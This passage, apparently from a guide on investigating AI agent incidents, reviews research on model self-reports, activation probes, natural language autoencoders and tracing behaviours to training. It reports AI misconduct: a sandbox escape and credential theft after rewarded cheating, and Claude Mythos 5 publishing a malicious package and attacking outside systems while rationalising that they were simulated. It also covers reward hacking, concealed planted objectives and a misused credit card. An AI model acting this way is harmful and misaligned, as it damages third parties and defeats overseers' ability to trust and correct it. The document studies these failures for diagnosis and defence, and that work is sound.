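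Binder, Chua and colleagues ran an influential version of the test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, then trained a second model to predict the same features of the first model's answers. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting it (36.6%), so the advantage did not come from one model being more capable.

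The models' failures in that study matter more to an investigator than their successes. The models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Asking a model whether something influenced it is much closer to an investigator's question than asking it to predict the second character of its output.

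*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objected that a model might predict its own behavior well merely because the same model produces both the prediction and the behavior. The study tested 21 open models that had no special training. For pairs of sentences that differed by a word, it compared the probabilities a model assigned to each sentence with the model's answer when asked which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of near-identical models, such as versions trained from a different random start. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

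Song and colleagues accept that larger or closed models might do better, but their result shows that a model can answer questions about a subject well without reporting the knowledge that drives its output.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Predicting an answer is different from explaining it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking models what caused their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each making a different type of purchase. One of them, "Macbeth", was buying a flat and had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height. The training data contained example choices but not the weights.

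Plunkett and colleagues then worked out the models' actual weights from new choices and asked the models to state them in a separate conversation. The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned these preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. Training the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best human figure the researchers cite is about 0.80.

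This is some of the best evidence that models can report causes of their decisions. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the actual weights unexplained, and training reduces that to about 45%. The researchers do not claim that the models introspected, because learning a preference may also teach a model to describe it. The models described how they weigh things in general, while an investigator wants to know what determined a particular decision.

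### Injected thoughts

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic directly tested the link between internal states and self-reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first appeared in 2025). He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents the word's concept. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

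At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It detected the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But detection depended on telling the models what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

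In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model tended to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is evidence of introspection. But the injection also led the model to say it had intended a word it never chose.

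*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) later reproduced the basic effect in open models, using 821 concepts. At the best settings, Qwen 235B detected an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14%. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and then make up the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

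An agent might similarly detect that something about a step was abnormal and then describe it with the familiar human phrase "I panicked". This is only an analogy, because nobody has run this experiment on an agent that had just deleted a database. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the further criticism that models cannot reliably distinguish interference with their internal states from manipulation of their input, so the apparent introspection may be simple anomaly detection.

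Training strongly affects what models say about themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections into its activations. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind its refusals, it detected 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, and this seems to suppress accurate reports too. If an agent says it has no access to its reasons, an investigator should give that answer no more weight than a confession.

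### Do explanations predict behaviour?

Injecting concepts into a model is far from ordinary use. A more practical test is whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do in a similar case. If the shop's agent explains that it acted because of the error message, a reader should expect it to act differently when the message changes.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

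gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations improved predictions on average.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence of a small amount of privileged access. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations gave a gain of 35.9% and those from other families gave 31.7%, nearly nine-tenths as much.

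The averages also hide explanations that led every predictor to the wrong answer, which made up about 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, which is closer to an incident. An AI investigator looked for unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30.

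The researchers then showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Training on the results of such experiments improved the models' answers considerably, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model that had read the same transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models on facts about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence that either had privileged access to its own behaviour.

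These results can both be right, since Mayne and colleagues found a slight advantage in larger models on well-defined classification tasks, while Karvonen and colleagues found none in two small models on less structured behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. No published study shows that a model has much more information about the cause of its own unexpected action than a capable outsider could infer from the transcript.

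### Training models to confess

Developers have tried to make models more candid by rewarding honesty. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's work on confessions (Joglekar et al., 2025). According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer, then writes a separate confession about it, and is rewarded for an honest confession regardless of how well it did the task. Separating the two rewards matters because a model that loses reward by admitting a shortcut will learn to hide shortcuts.

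The paper reports that false negatives, cases where the model misbehaved but did not confess, were rare. This is encouraging for monitoring, but an investigator also needs to know how often the model confesses to something it did not do, because a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained models on examples of factual mistakes on trivial questions, followed by admissions. The habit of admitting errors carried over to sabotage tasks, where the trained models were more likely to reveal hidden goals when questioned, even when instructed to conceal them.

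Both methods change the weights the model uses for its normal work. *Split Personality Training* instead puts its honest persona in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its task. This suits an investigation better, because investigators can attach the add-on after an incident, knowing it did not affect the model's behavior during it. They still have to test the add-on's account, since training it to disclose what it knows does not give it any extra information.

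It is easier to train a model to admit what it did than to explain why it did it. A grader can check whether a confession is complete by comparing the agent's commands with its instructions. It has no similar way to check why the agent ran those commands, so it can only reward an explanation for sounding right. To reward correct explanations, developers first need to establish the causes with replays. Karvonen and colleagues did this, with uneven results. The open-ended explanations their models were trained to write helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' specific, confident claims were often wrong.

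A model can explain a bias well in hindsight and still have it, as a small study shows. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their writers' ages, then revealed the correct matches and asked for explanations. DeepSeek V4 attributed its mistakes to stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, a more perceptive diagnosis than the other models usually gave. It had been right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average stated confidence of 88%. The study used only three texts, so it doesn't establish how common this is.

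### How to interview an agent

These findings suggest the steps below, which are listed in order. AI Investigations offers similar guidance, and its checklist for the first hours after an incident includes a warning not to ask the agent yet why it acted.

1. **Preserve the original session.** Any question becomes part of the agent's input, and an agent that still has tools may act on it. AI Investigations recommends revoking credentials first and shutting the agent down only as a last resort, because a shutdown can destroy evidence. Repairs can too. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback according to which it also restores the AI's conversation to the earlier point, so a user who recovers the data may erase the record of its deletion.
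2. **Question copies.** The investigator should make a copy of the session for each question and discard it afterwards. An answer that stays in the input can shape the next one, because the model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. As with replays, each question needs many copies, and the finding is a rate, such as "34 of 40 answers blamed the error message".
3. **Start with open questions.** "Describe what you did and what you knew at each step" gives the model less to agree with than "Did the error message mislead you?" In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, injections at one setting led Qwen to say that it felt as if it had hands in 29% of coherent trials. Pointed questions come later, and they should include some about causes that were not there, such as a disk-space warning that the agent never received. If the agent accepts the false cause as often as the real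 one, its agreement is worthless.
4. **Vary the wording.** Added text can change a result sharply, and in either direction. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas such a document made Qwen 32B more accurate. An investigator should try neutral, sympathetic and accusing versions, and distrust any motive that appears only in one of them.
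5. **Ask a different model.** It should receive the same transcript and the same questions about "the agent". If it gives the same explanation, the interview has added nothing to a careful reading of the record. If the answers differ, the agent may have inside knowledge, or the two models may simply favour different stories.
6. **Turn each answer into a prediction.** The investigator should write down what the explanation implies for an edited replay before running it. This is the only step that tests whether the explanation is true.

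Suppose the shop follows these steps, again with invented figures. The agent blames the error message in 34 of 40 copies, and a model from another developer does so in 35. The explanation implies that a correct message would prevent most of the deletions. The agent tries to delete the live database in 60 of 100 replays with the original message, and in 52 with the message "connection lost".

The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 22. The message may have contributed a little, but it did not cause most of the deletions. The agent and the outsider both consistently named it because it is the most obvious explanation in the transcript. The shop should next test the wording of the request, which neither model blamed.

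### Facts, intentions and causes

A self-report deserves the most weight on facts that were in the agent's input. An agent can find the relevant command in a thousand-step transcript faster than a person can, and the person can then check it. Self-reports about the state of outside systems deserve very little weight. A false report that a backup is gone may stop a user from trying to restore it, as nearly happened in Lemkin's case.

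An investigator has to distinguish a model's general tendencies from its intention at a particular moment. Models seem to know something about their tendencies. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after training on narrow data had made them broadly misaligned. Their average ratings were 0.62 after training on trivia and 0.36 after training on code, compared with near zero for unmodified models. The ratings shifted again after training that realigned the models. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models' self-reports can differ from their behaviour, depending on the subject of the training data. A statement such as "I tend to act before asking" is therefore a reason to test for that tendency. "I meant to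 help" is even weaker evidence, given how easily Lindsey induced a model to claim an intention.

An agent's confession after an incident is also weaker evidence than an admission in its reasoning before the act. People usually believe a human confession partly because the speaker has something to lose by confessing. An agent loses nothing, and it normally confesses after the user has said that something terrible happened. "I knew this was the live database" is much stronger evidence if the agent wrote it before the delete command than in reply to an angry question.

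There is a reasonable case for giving a model's self-reports about causes more weight than they usually get. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested improved predictions for all 18 models, and Plunkett and colleagues found that, after training, models' reports of their decision weights approached the best human accuracy. A customer who can't replay the model or examine its internals may have no other source of hypotheses, and asking the model takes almost no effort.

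The case for giving these explanations less weight is that the successes came under conditions unlike those of an incident. The tasks were simple choices with a few known features, and the models had no evident reason to mislead. Incidents are unusual by definition, and the advantage over an outsider disappeared in Karvonen and colleagues' work on unusual behaviour. Up to 15% of explanations also mislead every reader, so the average result is little help in judging a single case.

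Investigators should therefore use an agent's explanation to help decide which replay to run first. If they cannot run a replay, they can quote the explanation in the postmortem as the agent's output, alongside another model's interpretation of the same transcript, but they should record the cause as undetermined.

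## Tracing a behaviour to weights and training

The shop can use replays to show that a difference between two models lies in their weights. To find out what in the weights causes the difference, or how it got there, someone has to examine the model's internal activity and its training.

Investigators should separate two claims. The first is that the weights carry a disposition, meaning that the model tends to act in a certain way across many situations. Evidence for this comes from testing the model with different prompts and scaffolds and comparing it with other models. The second is that a particular part of training produced the disposition. This depends on how the model would have turned out without that part. Such a model usually doesn't exist, so the most direct evidence comes from training one and testing it for the disposition.

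The same behaviour can fit several dispositions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Only a level with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two habits. Similarly, a model may delete databases because it rushes or because it trusts error messages too much. Testing it with an error message that recommends waiting would help distinguish these explanations.

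### Probes and steering

As a model processes text, its layers represent each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines it, is a freshly fitted linear decoder that reads something from an activation. To find out whether the shop's agent registered that the database was live, an investigator could collect activations from runs where the target was live and runs where it was a test copy. The investigator then fits numbers *w* and *b* so that the score

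*w* · *h* + *b*

is high for the activations *h* from live databases and low for the rest, and applies the probe to the moment before the delete command.

The investigator has to check the probe on new examples with different wording, because the probe may have picked up something irrelevant, such as live databases having longer names. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information was present in the activation, not that the model used it.

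Steering tests whether the model uses it. As in Lindsey's injection experiments, the investigator adds a direction *v* that stands for a concept to the activation, with a strength *α*:

*h* → *h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

If a push towards "live" stops the deletions and a random push of the same size does not, the concept influences the behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Steering its activation at a single token from "reward" towards "penalty" produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction did. But the effect depended on small details of the setup, and the original behaviour did not recur on Anthropic's public service. In another test, steering changed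 the planned rhyme of a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

### Turning activations into text

An investigator using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, remove this requirement by describing an activation in ordinary text. An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The NLAs in the paper recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

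When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that the two models could have developed and that people would misread.

The method's most useful result for an investigator came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had been left in the original language, and later found such examples in the data.

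The researchers could not observe a model's beliefs directly, so they tested the descriptions by changing things that should make a model more or less suspicious that it was in a test. When they rewrote eleven sets of test prompts to be more realistic, signs of suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed level in every set. This supports using the descriptions to compare conditions, but a 20% rate of suspicion does not mean that the model is 20% confident that it is in a test.

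### How often the text is wrong

NLAs invent things. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims of four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models against the text each model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. When a sentence gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other wrong names.

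The same descriptions were informative enough that a reader model that saw nothing else could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim can also be correct about the activation, since a model can represent something that its input does not mention. But such claims, which are the ones an investigator wants, are hard to check.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the method used to train these autoencoders allows a description to pick out an activation without being true of it. Similarly, the philosopher Keith Donnellan argued that "the man drinking a martini" may lead a listener to the right guest even if his glass contains water.

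Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of such claims was substantial but roughly constant. They give more weight to general themes than to specific details, and to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, because both kinds are more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the input text.

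Rewarding accuracy helps to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy rose substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

The researchers also tested whether an NLA's description can show what caused an error, which is what an investigator most wants to know. In a version of the hint test, they gave a small model questions with a mark beside a wrong option, then removed the mark to check whether it had caused the model's errors. A judge tried to tell from the NLA's description which errors the mark had caused. The scores improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised them further. The researchers suggest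 this may be because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done if the input had been different.

Karvonen and colleagues reached a similar result with ordinary conversations. They gave an AI investigator a transcript and asked whether a certain edit would change the model's behaviour. The investigator predicted no better with access to NLAs or to two other tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA output explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of cases. They also found that Claude Opus, given a description of the behaviour, could guess the cause in each of four published NLA case studies, including the one on language switching.

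An investigator should therefore treat an NLA's output as a source of hypotheses. Anthropic called similar evidence only weakly suggestive when it analysed its own incidents.

### A planted objective

Interpretability tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers plant an objective in a model and an auditor has to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created the best-known example in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused it to test NLAs. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents describing an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting flaws in its scoring.

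In the tests in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026), the auditors were AI agents. Those with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no training data won 12–15% of the time, and those without an NLA won less than 3%. The researchers had adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may have favoured the auditors with an NLA.

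Agents that could search all the training data sometimes did worse than agents that could search only the initial training documents. They expected the fault to come from later training, searched mainly there and missed the invented study. A human investigator with a favourite theory could easily make the same mistake.

These successes may not carry over to incidents. A planted objective tends to show up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the request is for an omelette. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, so it does not stand out.

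### Searching the training

Developers have four main ways to connect a disposition to training, and the evidence they give becomes stronger roughly in the order below.

**Comparing checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Testing several in order shows when a behaviour appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned to do this, and changed the training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). Dating a behaviour narrows the search for its cause, but anything that happened in those three days could still be the cause.

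Investigators can also compare what two checkpoints represent internally. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most versions.

The developer can search the training transcripts for the behaviour and, if it occurred, check whether it earned higher rewards by comparing attempts at the same task with and without it. This search can miss training data that caused the behaviour but contains no examples of it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat at its tasks could raise or lower the amount of cheating, although none of them demonstrated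 it.

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Investigators can use these estimates to rank the examples that may have contributed to a behaviour, without retraining the model. The estimates are approximate and work badly for behaviours that depend on thousands of examples together.

In retraining, the developer trains the model again with one component removed or added and everything else unchanged. Removing a component applies the but-for test to training, by checking whether the behaviour still appears without it. Adding a component can show that it is able to produce the behaviour, but not that it did so in the released model.

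In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested a suspected cause by adding it to a model's training. They trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack in their simulations. Afterwards, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader, so ordinary tests would probably have missed this tendency.

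The contrast between the two checkpoints is strong evidence that rewarded cheating can create a willingness to attack. Qi and colleagues still call it only a "plausible risk factor" in the real incidents. They deliberately concentrated faulty environments in training, whereas developers normally try to remove them, and a high concentration may have effects that a low one does not.

### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

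OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit to a specific reward. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it came mainly from users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

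The system prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to use playful language, which could have fully explained the goblin and gremlin mentions. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions also rose during training in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it, so the habit must be in the weights.

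OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, and OpenAI then used the model's answers as examples in later training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This is better evidence than timing alone, because the reward comparison identifies a mechanism and the samples without the prompt rule out the simplest alternative. It is still weaker than evidence from retraining. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the discovery, and the account gives no results for a model trained without the reward. This is also an easy case because a computer can count the word "goblin", whereas a person or another model has to judge whether behaviour is reckless.

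### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic attempted a harder version of this analysis after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a security exercise. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was doing. Anthropic wanted to know whether training had taught the model to reason this way.

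It first needed a measure. Anthropic wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tempted models to reason this way, such as one in which publishing a package would break the rules of an exercise. It ran each five times per model, and an AI grader scored the 60 runs from 1 (best) to 10. A poor score might go to a model that argued that publishing a package isn't really "attacking" the registry. These are approximate results:

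| Model | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6 | 5–7 | up to 5.9 |
| Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 5 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Anthropic concludes that the behaviour has generally decreased over time, although Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. Across training checkpoints, the median for Opus 5 fell from 5 early in reinforcement learning to 1 by the middle, while Mythos 5.1 had a median of 1 at every stage tested.

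Anthropic then searched the training transcripts with an AI classifier. It flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it:

| Model | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Midway through training, the rates were between 1.7% and 3.0%, and the cases were mild. In 42.1% of the cases flagged for Mythos 5, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests would not check the rule it was breaking. It used the excuse that nothing was real in only 0.5%.

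A separate search looked for reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused because its surroundings were simulated. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained one, mostly in tasks on mock websites where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model used a colleague's credit card and justified it by saying it was in a sandbox. Within such tasks, the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The model was right that those websites were fake, but Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

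Because none of these rates rose during training, Anthropic infers that its environments were not consistently rewarding the behaviour. This inference is reasonable but indirect. A habit that stayed at 2% might have disappeared without a reward. OpenAI compared the rewards for attempts with and without the habit, but Anthropic does not report that comparison. The mild cases may also be the wrong thing to count, because Opus 5 improved greatly on the 12 scenarios while its rate of mild cases stayed the same.

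The strongest evidence comes from a fork, in which two training runs continue from one checkpoint. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had trained a version that included a few early "alignment environments". These give the model a task that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that they made the model lazy, and released a version trained without them, which employees found much more usable. For the later analysis, it compared the released model with a run that used a broader set of alignment environments:

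| Snapshot | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning | 6 | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Run with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |

Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the environments out was a mistake that contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

### A likely contributor without a root cause

The fork shows that more alignment environments would probably have reduced biased reasoning. It can't show where the biased reasoning came from, because the shared checkpoint already had a median of 6 before the two runs separated. Both runs then improved, one more than the other.

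The comparison has other weaknesses. Each branch is a single training run, and Anthropic had judged the small differences between its two original versions to be within the normal variation between runs. Scoring a snapshot many times measures that snapshot more precisely, but doesn't show how much a second run of the same training would differ. The released version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and stopping to ask would have saved the shop's database. Anthropic does not say whether the other branch had the same rewards. If it didn't, part of the gap could come from teaching the model not to stop and ask.

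The measure also does not single out Mythos 5, which scored better than Opus 4.6 on the 12 scenarios. Yet in a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. Something besides biased reasoning, at least as the scenarios measure it, must have made Mythos 5 more dangerous. Anthropic suspects that rewarded cheating contributed, and in April it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various faults. But successive models were trained on different mixtures of tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one kind of task.

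A fix that works is also weak evidence about the cause, because the same fix can work for different causes. Training a model to accept failure should reduce reckless persistence whether the recklessness came from faulty environments, simulated websites or the original training text. OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins in its coding agent Codex to a reward, but suppressed them with a line in the prompt. To establish an origin, a developer would have to start from a version of the model that predates the behaviour, remove only the suspected component, and repeat the training often enough to rule out chance.

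### What outsiders can do

Few people outside a developer can attempt any of this, because reading activations requires the weights, and searching the training requires saved checkpoints, training transcripts and reward code. Computing power is another barrier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for an open model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the main phase took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Retraining a leading model takes far more computing power.

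Outsiders can study the same mechanisms in models they control. After Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its production environments became misaligned more broadly, the UK AI Security Institute investigated the effect by running its own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom described the work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and published their code and some checkpoints. Work like this can show whether a proposed cause is capable of producing a behaviour, but not that the cause was present when a company trained a particular model.

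The shop can send the developer the replays and report that its model attempts the deletion more often than a rival model under the same conditions. It can also ask whether earlier checkpoints do the same and whether any recent change to training discouraged the model from asking questions. Only the developer can answer, and the shop cannot independently check the answers.

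## How the Claude cybersecurity incidents were diagnosed

In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests. To diagnose the incidents, Anthropic had nearly everything the shop lacks. It could read the models' full reasoning, replay the runs and examine the weights. It still revised its first diagnosis within six weeks.

### The July diagnosis

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar cases and found three within a day. It described them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

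All three incidents involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In its prompts, Anthropic described the setting as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises.

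Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model lost its target, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

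Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic's prompts had given the models false information, and the models wrote that the systems they met were part of the exercise. Anthropic inferred that the models believed this, "arguably reasonably". It was encouraged that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

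The July report already contained evidence against this reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections, which were genuine, and partly because the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

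In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which it also tried to trace to Mythos 5's training, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In July, Anthropic had described only Opus 4.7 as continuing after it had recognised a real system, but by September the company was most worried about Mythos 5.

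*If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that when researchers have looked into alarming behaviour by models, they have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, the benign explanation came first, and closer study moved the diagnosis away from it.

### The search for more cases

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search them, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed set.

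This incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times to give up. During the same run, it entered a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

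Finding those four incidents is only a modest test of the search. A method that catches half of all such incidents would catch all four 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude had cleared would have given a better estimate of what the search missed.

### Several methods, one transcript

Mythos 5's run contains about 1,880 actions. Anthropic studied it in more ways than any of the others:

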